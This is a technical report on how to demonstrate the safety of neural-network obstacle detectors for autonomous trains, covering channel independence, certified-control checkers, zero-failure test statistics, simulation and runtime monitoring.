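EN 50129 offers little help with this question. Gleirscher and colleagues acknowledge that redundancy counts under the standard as protection against random hardware faults, but not against errors that a network has learned.

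The argument for hardware independence is that the channels have different cameras, processor boards, power supplies and wiring, with no connection between them before the voter. This is good evidence that a broken cable or failed processor would affect only one channel, but it does not show that the software in each channel tends to miss different people.

The proposed check for the software uses a chi-squared test, a standard test for a statistical relationship. Both channels process the same pictures, and an algorithm identifies the pixels that were essential to each result. The test then checks whether the two sets of pixels are independent. If they are not, developers must retrain the network or change its structure.

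The test could wrongly reject or wrongly accept a pair of channels. Two good channels should both rely on the pixels that show a person, so the test might reject them for detecting the person correctly. In another pair, one channel might rely on people's legs and the other on their heads and shoulders. The pixels could then pass the test as independent, even though both channels miss someone in a dark coat at dusk because the whole figure blends into the background.

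SAFEXPLAIN's *Moving from automated trains to autonomous trains* (2023) proposes that such explanations also be used during operation, to diagnose faults in redundant systems. The article describes a planned railway case study and reports no results.

Counting how often the channels miss the same obstacle would be more convincing. Suppose developers run two channels through 10,000 encounters and each misses 500. If the misses are independent, both channels should miss the same obstacle about 25 times. If this happens 70 times, some of the misses share a cause, and the developers can examine those 70 encounters to find it. They should make the same comparison separately for each condition in the ODD, such as dusk or light fog. An assessor could also ask for tests in which engineers create a suspected shared cause, for example by pointing all the cameras towards a low sun.

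Developers can demonstrate a moderately low joint miss rate by counting misses in tests, but not an extremely low one. A joint miss rate of 0.7% would meet safe.trAIn's limit of 1%, and a few thousand representative encounters could be enough to demonstrate it. To show directly that all six freight train channels fail together no more than once in 830,000 demands, developers would need about 2.5 million independent encounters without a joint miss. A proposer who claims such a low rate therefore has to rely mainly on arguments about the design. It is safer to assume a cautiously high share of common failures and accept that adding channels will bring little benefit.

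### Can simple software check a neural network?

A second component can check the first component's answer instead of looking for obstacles itself. Checking an answer is sometimes much easier than finding it. Jackson and colleagues proposed an architecture of this kind for cars in 2021, called certified control. The learned component supplies a certificate, which contains its result and the information needed to check it. A small conventional program then accepts or rejects the certificate, and engineers can verify that program by established methods.

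Henon (2025), in *New Methods for Safety Demonstrations*, presents a prototype of this kind from CLEARSY, a French company that develops safety-critical software. It looks for free track instead of obstacles. A neural network receives a picture from one camera and marks the path of the track as far as it can see. A conventional safety controller then uses the picture from a second camera to check the path in three steps:

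1. It looks for the edges of rails on the left and right of the proposed path.
2. It checks that the rails fit the geometry of a real track, parallel and 1,435 millimetres apart, with plausible curves and slopes.
3. It calculates the distance to the end of the verified path.

The controller's task is simple because it searches only along the lines that the network proposes. If it cannot verify any track, it reports a free distance of zero. A fallen tree across the rails interrupts the lines, so the verified path ends at the tree even if the network was never trained on images of fallen trees.

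CLEARSY's central safety requirement is that the reported distance must always be shorter than the track that is actually free. The engineers divide this into four smaller claims: the geometric formulas are correct, the code implements them correctly, the computer is reliable, and any path the controller accepts is actually free. None of these claims depends on the network. If the network proposes a wrong path, the controller should reject it, so the error causes a delay but does not reduce safety.

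The team trained the network on only 650 images from a train simulator game, and it reached about 90% accuracy. Henon says that the method works in this case and could make the highest safety levels possible, but calls the result a proof of concept rather than a product. The cameras had no zoom and measured distances poorly, and overestimating a distance violates the central safety requirement. The train would also stop whenever snow covered the rails, even if there were no obstacle.

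Railway assessors are familiar with formulas, code and computers, but the claim that an accepted path is free is harder to defend. Henon argues that only a free track can look like two parallel lines at the correct spacing. However, seeing the rails does not prove that the space above and beside them is empty.

A carriage 2.8 metres wide extends almost 70 centimetres beyond each rail, so on straight track a person standing just outside a rail is in the train's path but hides neither rail from a camera in the middle of the train. If the camera is 3 metres above the rails, a child 1.2 metres tall and 40 centimetres wide who stands midway between them also hides neither rail, only sleepers and ballast. The network may still end its path at the child, but the safety argument cannot rely on that, so the three checks could pass with someone on the track.

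### What happens when the checker rejects a correct report?

KI-LOK, a German research project on certifying AI for trains, applied certified control to shunting signals. Roßbach and Leuschel's *Certified Control for Train Sign Classification* describes a checker for three similar-looking signs. Sh0 means stop, while Sh1 and Wn7 allow the train to pass. All three contain two half-circles, and the angle of these half-circles differs between the signs.

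The network sends the checker the picture, the type of sign it has recognised and a box around the sign. The checker crops the picture to the box, converts it to greyscale and looks for two shapes of similar size and angle that do not overlap. The angle must be within 18 degrees of the expected value, which is 0 degrees for Sh0, 45 for Sh1 and 90 for Wn7. If no pair of shapes fits, the checker rejects the sign.

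Roßbach and Leuschel tested three sizes of network on 28,283 generated images containing 43,638 signs. The networks produced between 3,545 and 5,944 false detections without the checker, and between zero and three with it. The check took about 0.7 milliseconds, so it would hardly delay the train's response.

But the checker also rejected 10–15% of the correct detections, which raised the share of signs missed from 39–48% with the networks alone to 48–53%. The images contained deliberate blur and noise, so these figures do not predict performance on a real line. Roßbach and Leuschel had not yet verified the checker, although certified control is meant to make that verification possible.

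In *Using Formal Models, Safety Shields and Certified Control*, Gruteser, Roßbach and colleagues (2024) then examined how such rejections affect a moving train. They connected the real network and checker to a formal model of a small shunting yard. In some runs, they added a safety shield, a set of rules that uses a map of the signals to ignore any reported in the wrong place and to stop the train if the network misses one shown on the map. They ran 500 simulations for each combination.

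| Certificate checker | Safety shield | Runs without a dangerous situation | Distance travelled, in model units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | 100% | 6.4 |
| On | Off | 63.2% | 221.2 |
| Off | On | 82.8% | 247.8 |
| On, except for stop signals | On | 80.4% | 247.0 |
| On | On | 63.0% | 216.8 |

The perfect score in the first row is misleading because the network reported so many nonexistent stop signals that the train always halted before it reached a real one. Once the checker had removed the false detections, the train could move far enough to get into danger.

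Adding the checker to the shield made the result worse. Gruteser and colleagues traced this to signals that returned to stop after the network had correctly recognised them as allowing the train to pass. If the checker rejected the new stop signal, the shield no longer intervened, and the train could run past it. Exempting stop signals from the check avoided most of this decline, but about one run in five still ended in a dangerous situation.

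When CLEARSY's controller rejects a path, the free distance shrinks and the train slows down or stops, whereas when KI-LOK's checker rejects a stop signal, the system discards the report and the train may continue. An obstacle detector should follow CLEARSY's rule. If a checker cannot confirm that an object is a person, the train should still treat it as an unknown object and slow down, even though this causes more false alarms.

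Neither rule helps when every component misses a person. KI-LOK's checker can examine only what the network has found, and Roßbach and Leuschel leave signs the network misses to other measures, such as systematic test cases. The safety shield can detect that a signal is missing because the map shows where it should be, but no map shows where a person will step onto the track.

CLEARSY's approach is more promising here because it requires evidence that the track is free before the train may proceed. But that evidence would have to cover the whole clearance profile to protect people beside or between the rails. A lidar could help by checking whether its pulses reach the track bed throughout that space, but a child far ahead may fit between the pulses.

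## What must tests and monitoring show?

Developers must show how often the whole detection system misses an obstacle, however many channels and checkers it combines. The most direct way is to run the system through many encounters with obstacles and count the misses.

If the true miss rate is p, the chance of getting through n independent encounters without a miss is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below p, a developer needs enough encounters to bring this chance down to 5%:

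n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p).

The last column of the table shows how many encounters the same claim takes if the detector misses one obstacle during the test.

| Claimed limit on misses | Encounters needed with no miss | Encounters needed with one miss |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 4,740 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | about 47,400 |

A detector must miss far fewer obstacles than the limit allows to have a good chance of passing. One that misses 0.5% of obstacles has only about a 22% chance of completing 299 encounters without a miss, and one that misses 0.1% has about a 74% chance.

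A developer whose detector fails may improve it and try again, but the safety case has to list the failed attempts, because a detector that misses in exactly 1% of encounters has about an even chance of passing at least once in 14 attempts. The developer must also set the detector's sensitivity before the test. Raising it afterwards until no misses remain fits the detector to those encounters, so the next test needs new ones.

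Small tests can also fail to show which of two systems is better. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) compares two methods of estimating people's age from photographs, using test sets of 60, 200, 600 and 1,550 pictures with no errors allowed. The method with the smaller average error did better only on the two larger sets. One possible explanation in the paper is that the other method makes more very large errors, which small samples seldom contain.

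### What counts as one encounter?

Errors in successive pictures of the same obstacle are not independent, so 300 pictures from one approach count as one encounter.

*SynRailObs* (2025) presents a set of computer-generated pictures of obstacles on railway tracks and reports neural networks' scores on single pictures and whole events. On single pictures, the networks reached a mean average precision above 50%. This score rises when a network finds more objects and falls when it reports objects that are not there. An event is a 15-second video at ten pictures a second, and it is classified as containing an obstacle if the network detects one in most of the 150 pictures. The networks classified more than 90% of events correctly.

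The event score is closer to what a safety case needs, but it ignores timing. At 80 km/h, a train covers 333 metres in 15 seconds. If the video ended at the obstacle, a detector that reported it only in the last eight seconds would still pass the majority vote. The train would then be less than 180 metres away, and the example train needs 375 metres to stop. Accuracy also combines missed obstacles with false alarms, so a detector could score 90% and still have a high miss rate. A test for a safety case should count an encounter as a success only if the detector triggered the required response in time.

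Separate encounters are not always independent either. If a team drives towards the same mannequin 30 times in one afternoon, all 30 runs have the same weather and the same coat on the mannequin. A standard correction divides the number of runs by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs per session and ρ is the correlation between runs in the same session. With ten sessions of 30 runs and a correlation of 0.1, the 300 runs count as about 77 independent encounters. If the system never misses the mannequin, the upper limit on its miss rate is 3.8% instead of 1%.

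Any such limit applies only to the conditions from which the encounters came. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) explicitly requires representative test data in its calculation for a network that detects signs. The safety analysis allows the network to miss at most 12.4% of signs per image, and the developers set a stricter limit of 10% for the test. The margin of 2.4 percentage points leaves some room for worse performance on new images, but it would not make up for a test that contained no snow.

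### When may developers pool their results?

An ODD with five kinds of weather, four of terrain, three of light and six of obstacle has 360 combinations. Showing a miss rate below 1% in each would take 360 × 299 = 107,640 encounters without a miss, or over 21 years of testing at 20 encounters a day, 250 days a year. Even then, a detector that missed only 0.1% of obstacles in every combination would probably have at least one miss in about 93 of the 360.

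Developers therefore have to pool results, counting encounters from different combinations together. If they draw 299 encounters in the proportions found in service, a test without a miss supports a limit of 1% on the average miss rate. But many combinations would not appear in the test at all. If one encounter in 360 involved a child in snow at dusk, a detector that missed all of these children but nothing else would have a 44% chance of passing.

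Pooling is easiest to defend when there is a physical reason why a condition should not affect detection and measurements confirm that it doesn't. Terrain, for example, mainly determines when an obstacle comes into view. If the test starts at that moment, the developers may be able to treat the four kinds of terrain as one, which leaves 90 combinations and 26,910 encounters. They would still have to check that the dark wall of a cutting does not make people harder to detect.

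Counting misses is a poor way to check whether results from embankments and cuttings can be pooled. A detector that missed 3% of people in cuttings would still have about a one-in-five chance of getting through 50 encounters there without a miss. Developers learn more from detection distances, because every encounter adds a measurement. Pooling is reasonable if the detector finds people at 420 metres on embankments and 410 metres in cuttings, but not if it finds them at only 290 metres in cuttings.

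Test results are harder to pool across light and weather conditions. On the *SynRailObs* pictures, the networks scored between 0.497 and 0.637 in normal and rainy conditions but below 0.5 in fog and darkness, which the paper calls unacceptable for safety-critical use. The drop is a good reason to test fog and darkness separately, although 0.5 is not a meaningful boundary, since one of the scores in normal and rainy conditions also falls below it.

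Another approach is to test only the hardest case, such as a child in a dark coat, and argue that the detector will also find easier ones, such as an adult in a bright coat. However, the program in the Munich simulation found small cubes and missed large ones, so developers should at least test a sample of the supposedly easy cases.

A team can also search for defects by choosing encounters so that every pair of conditions occurs at least once. In this example, that takes at least 30 encounters, since five kinds of weather and six kinds of obstacle already form 30 pairs. Such a test may reveal that the system detects children poorly in snow, but it does not give a miss rate.

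### How does the Bremen method estimate a network's errors?

Weather and terrain are categories that people choose, and a neural network may group pictures differently. Peleska and colleagues at the University of Bremen therefore propose a test based on how the particular network groups pictures.

They begin with the ordinary method, which is to show the network independent pictures of obstacles, calculate the share it misses and add a margin for chance. They need 367,702 pictures to measure a miss rate of about 4% to within 0.1 percentage points with 99.9% confidence. This is far more than 299 because they want to measure the rate precisely, not just show that it lies below a limit. They object to this method mainly because nobody can show that the pictures are independent samples for the network. Two obstacles that look different to a person may make the network do nearly the same calculation,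 so a large test could still leave parts of the network unexamined.

Their alternative has five steps:

1. Sort the pictures into classification clusters. Each cluster contains pictures with the same kind of content and the same result, such as all pictures of a person that the network classifies as clear track.
2. Divide each cluster into equivalence classes. Two pictures belong to the same class if software can turn one gradually into the other, by changing the pixel values in straight steps, without changing the network's result on the way.
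3. Draw new pictures at random, in batches large enough for each batch to contain every known class at least once.
4. Calculate the share of missed obstacles in each batch. The average is the estimate, and the differences between batches determine its upper limit.
5. If a picture fits no known class, add a new class, enlarge the batches if necessary and continue. Stop when no new classes appear and a simulation shows that any class still undiscovered must be very rare.

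For detectors that use conventional image processing, *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* describes a simpler version, in which a class contains all pictures that take the same path through the program.

Peleska and colleagues give an example with invented inputs. With ten types of obstacle and at most two on the track at once, there are 55 possible combinations. They assume three classes of missed obstacles and three classes of false alarms for each combination, or 330 classes in total. If 2% of all pictures are missed obstacles, each class of missed obstacles occurs about once in 8,250 pictures. It takes 52,617 pictures on average to hit every class, and batches of 90,000 were always large enough in the team's simulations. With five batches, or 450,000 pictures, the upper limit on missed obstacles is about 2.1% of pictures, at 99.9% confidence.

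For the stopping rule, the team simulated an undiscovered class. If one picture in 10,000 belonged to it, every batch should have contained an example. All five simulated batches contained one until the frequency fell to one in 100,000, when one batch had none. The team concludes that any undiscovered class must be at least that rare. A direct calculation supports this, since a class with that frequency would be absent from all 450,000 pictures only about 1% of the time.

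The mathematics proves that the network gives the same result for all pictures along an unbroken path of the kind described in step 2, but not that the collection of pictures represents the railway. If the collection has no pictures of people in wheelchairs, the test can't sample any, so the limit of one in 100,000 does not cover them. The method gives a miss rate per picture, so developers still have to work out how often misses last for a whole encounter.

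Half of the pictures in the example show no obstacle, so the 2% error share means that 4% of the obstacles are missed, with an upper limit of about 4.2%. The upper limit is slightly above the 4% per channel that the Bremen freight-train calculation assumes. The class-based test also needs more pictures than the ordinary method, which would need only about 188,000 for a margin of 0.1 percentage points at an error share of 2%. The additional pictures strengthen the argument that the test has covered the network.

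In the 2023 report, the team tried out the search for classes on handwritten digits, treating 0, 1 and 2 as obstacles and the other digits as clear track. The network made 6 critical errors on the 60,000 training pictures and 52 on 10,000 new ones. Its error rate was therefore 52 times as high on the new pictures, which is a good reason to keep test pictures out of the training. The experiment is weak evidence that the method will work on a railway, because each digit has 784 grey pixels while a colour picture in ordinary high definition contains over six million values. The team expected the method to cope with colour pictures and planned to try it on real railway recordings next.

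### Where can the encounters come from?

No single source provides enough encounters that are both realistic and varied. The table compares the four main ones.

| Source | What it can establish | What it cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
| Staged obstacles on a test track | Whether the real train detects an object and responds in time | How often it would miss real people and rare obstacles |
| Recorded data | How different versions of the detector perform on the same real scenes | Performance in conditions that nobody has recorded |
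| Simulation | Whether there are defects in situations too rare or dangerous to stage | The miss rate in service, unless the pictures are close enough to reality |
| Silent running on trains with drivers | The false alarm rate and performance in everyday service | A low miss rate for rare obstacles within a reasonable time |

Of these sources, only **staged encounters** test everything from the camera to the brakes with a known obstacle at a measured distance. At 20 a day, a team could complete 299 in three working weeks, but few test tracks offer fog, snow and low sun in that time. Earlier trials were much smaller. Even if each of the 49 autonomous runs in the Dutch trial had included one independent encounter without a miss, the result would support only an upper limit of about 6% on the miss rate. Tests with mannequins also leave out human behavior such as crouching, hesitating or running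 after a dog.

**Recorded data** let developers test a new version overnight on scenes that took months to collect. But ordinary journeys contain few obstacles, and Peleska and colleagues wrote in 2023 that no public data set of real obstacles on railways existed. They planned to add artificial obstacles to OSDaR23, a public collection of railway sensor data from the German Centre for Rail Traffic Research and the infrastructure company DB Netz.

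Recordings also lose value as a test when developers use them repeatedly. If a team compares 20 versions of a network on the same recordings and keeps the best, part of that version's success will be luck. An assessor could prevent this by holding back some recordings until the developers have chosen the final version. The recordings should also come from a camera mounted at the same height as the vehicle's and of the same type, because a different lens changes how large a distant person appears.

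Simulation can repeat an encounter a thousand times while changing only the position of the sun. The Munich runs showed how useful this is for finding defects. But a thousand simulated encounters without a miss show only that the detector works on simulated pictures.

In **silent running**, or shadow mode, the detector processes real images on a train with a driver but has no influence on the brakes. Zeller and Schnitzer name it, along with dedicated test tracks, as a way to check whether a learned detector can cope with data from real operation. They do not give results from either.

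The main limitation is how rarely trains meet obstacles. If a train meets one that requires a stop every 10,000 hours, meeting 299 takes about three million hours. A fleet of 100 trains, each in service for 5,000 hours a year, would need about six years. False alarms are much easier to measure because every hour on empty track provides evidence. To support a limit of one false emergency stop in 10,000 hours with 95% confidence, the same fleet has to run for about 30,000 hours without one, which takes about 22 days.

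The railway also has to find out what the detector missed. It can look for moments when the driver braked or sounded the horn and the detector reported nothing. But if the driver and the detector both miss someone who then steps aside, nobody will know the encounter happened. And once a person has left the track because the driver sounded the horn, nobody can tell whether the detector would have reported them in time.

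### How close are synthetic pictures to real ones?

Schnitzer and colleagues check whether results from synthetic pictures hold for real ones by comparing the network's performance on both. They use the same kind of limit as in their test for inaccurate labels. Both sets must contain similar shares of each kind of weather and object, because if the real pictures include more fog, for example, the comparison will measure the effect of fog as well as the effect of the simulation.

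Schnitzer and colleagues do not consider equal scores sufficient, because the result depends heavily on which pictures the developers choose. Their other measurement therefore compares the network's internal responses. Software records how strongly the neurons in selected layers respond to real and to synthetic pictures, then calculates the distance between the two patterns. If the distance is too large, the network processes synthetic pictures differently and the developers should not rely on them. As with the labels, Schnitzer and colleagues do not specify either limit.

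A sensible way to judge the distance between synthetic and real pictures would be to compare it with the distance between two sets of real pictures, such as sets from different lines. If the synthetic pictures differ from real ones no more than the two real sets differ from each other, they are at least plausible substitutes.

Developers could also recreate real encounters in the simulator one by one. The detector might miss 10 people in 200 staged encounters and also miss 10 in the 200 simulated copies. If only two people were missed in both sets, the simulator would not predict which people the detector will miss, even though the miss rates match. It might then be useful for finding programming errors, but not for estimating the miss rate in new conditions.

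Developers can also alter real pictures. *SETA* (2026) describes tests of a railway vision system with artificial snow, frost, fog, blur and noise. Nobody has to label the pictures for these tests, because the system should find the same objects before and after the change. If the system finds a signal in the original picture but misses it after developers add light fog, they have found a weakness. But if it misses a person in both versions, the results match and the test does not reveal the error.

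Fog added to a picture may also lack important features of real fog, which hides distant objects more than near ones and scatters light from the train's headlamps back into the camera. An assessor should therefore ask for at least some real pictures of every condition the developers tested with altered ones.

### What must the train check while it is running?

Tests cannot include everything the train will meet in service, so the train also needs a runtime monitor. This separate function checks whether the pictures and operating conditions still resemble those for which the developers have evidence.

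One type of monitor checks for images unlike those used in training. It can compare the responses of the network's neurons with those recorded during training and flag an image if they differ too much. To test it, developers can leave one kind of scene, such as snow, out of the training and measure how often the monitor flags it. A good result does not guarantee that the monitor will recognise a situation nobody has thought of, and safe.trAIn did not demonstrate a reliable method for this.

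Leaving the ODD is sometimes easier to detect. The train measures its speed and position, so it can tell when it has reached a stretch of line it is not approved for. It can also estimate visibility from mapped objects. If the detector normally finds overhead line masts at 500 metres but now finds none beyond 300, something has reduced its range. The example train can stop within 300 metres from about 71 km/h on level track, so it should slow to that speed or less. This check would work for fog, a dirty lens and a misaligned camera. But a mast is taller than a person and always in the same place, so finding it does not prove that the detector would find someone in a dark coat at the same distance.

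The monitor will sometimes raise false alarms, so slowing down is a good first response, as it is for objects of uncertain class. Running one kilometre at 40 km/h instead of 80 adds about 45 seconds, plus the time for braking and accelerating. A timetable can absorb such delays if they are rare.

Slowing down does not help if the detector cannot recognise the object at any distance. If the doubt persists, or if the monitor itself fails, the train should stop at a suitable place and wait for a person to take over. The developers also have to test this whole sequence, because a correct warning is useless if it comes too late for the train to stop before the object.

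### How would the railway notice that the detector is getting worse?

Counting missed obstacles detects data drift too slowly after approval. If drift raised the miss rate from 1% to 2%, the fleet of 100 trains would miss one obstacle every year instead of one every two years, and it would take many years to detect that difference.

The railway therefore needs measurements that are available every day. The distance at which each train detects masts, signals and people on platforms can reveal a gradual decline. If one train's range falls while the others stay the same, its camera probably needs attention. If the whole fleet's range falls after a software update, engineers should suspect the update. Zeller and Schnitzer also want the monitor to detect changes in the mix of scenes, since an unchanged detector can still encounter more of the situations in which it performs badly.

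Rare events still matter because each one may reveal a new cause. The train should save its sensor data from before every emergency stop, horn signal and impact, and the operator should share the results with the manufacturer and other operators of the same detector. A detector with a true miss rate of 1% has about an 18% chance of missing at least one of the first 20 obstacles, so one early miss does not disprove a claimed miss rate of 1%. The miss must still be investigated, because the whole fleet may share the weakness.

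The train also needs equipment to detect impacts, because there is no driver to feel them. *Driving-Over Detection in the Railway Environment* compares three methods of detecting when a wheel has run over something. A neural network reached a mean accuracy of 99.6% on the test data, while the other two methods, which used fixed thresholds, reached 85% and 88.6%.

This equipment could reveal obstacles that the detector missed, but even an accuracy of 99.6% could produce many false alarms over a working day. If the software made one judgement every second and 0.4% of its judgements on clear track were false alarms, it would report about 14 nonexistent impacts an hour. Someone could check each report against the camera pictures, but only after the software had filtered out most of the false ones. The equipment would also miss people who got out of the way at the last moment, although these near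 misses are the best early warning of a fatal accident.

### Which evidence must the developers renew after a change?

A safety case describes a particular detector on a particular railway, and both will change. The table shows what some common changes affect.

| Change | What the proposer has to show again | What may remain valid |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining the network | Miss rate, false alarm rate and any claim that channels fail independently | Hazard analysis, braking logic |
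| New type of camera | The same, plus detection distances and the monitor's thresholds | Hazard analysis, braking logic |
| New route | Lines of sight, map accuracy, frequency of obstacles and performance in new conditions | Miss rates for conditions already tested |
| Higher speed | Braking distances and whether each detection is still early enough | Recordings, which developers can evaluate again |

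Retraining has the widest effect, because it can change the result for any picture. In the Bremen method, the equivalence classes are specific to one trained network, so developers must identify them again and repeat the tests after retraining. They may reuse recorded test pictures only if those pictures were not used in the retraining.

Developers should compare the old and new networks on each encounter. A new version may detect five people whom the old one missed, but miss two whom the old one detected. It detects more people overall, but the two new misses could share a cause that matters on a particular line. For example, both people may have been in front of a dark wall, and the line may have a station where everyone crosses the track in front of one.

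In the European procedure described earlier, the proposer decides whether a change is significant. The proposer must also consider earlier changes it judged insignificant, so a manufacturer cannot avoid a full assessment by splitting a large change into small updates. For a learned detector, the size of an update is a poor guide to its significance. A manufacturer could agree with the assessor in advance which tests every update must pass and which results would require a full assessment.

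A change of route can invalidate the proof even if the detector stays the same. For example, a detector might miss 3% of obstacles at dusk and 0.5% at other times. On a line where 10% of encounters happen at dusk, it misses 0.75% overall and meets a limit of 1%. On a commuter line where 40% happen at dusk, it misses 1.5% and exceeds the limit. Both lines may lie within the approved ODD, so the operator has to compare how often each condition occurs on them, as well as check that the ODD permits it.

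An increase in speed has a similar effect. The example train needs about 375 metres to stop from 80 km/h and about 580 metres from 100 km/h. If the train has to stop, a detection at 450 metres counts as a success at 80 km/h but as a miss at 100 km/h. If the recordings include the distance of every detection, the developers can calculate the new miss rate without repeating the journeys, but they still have to test the brakes at the higher speed.
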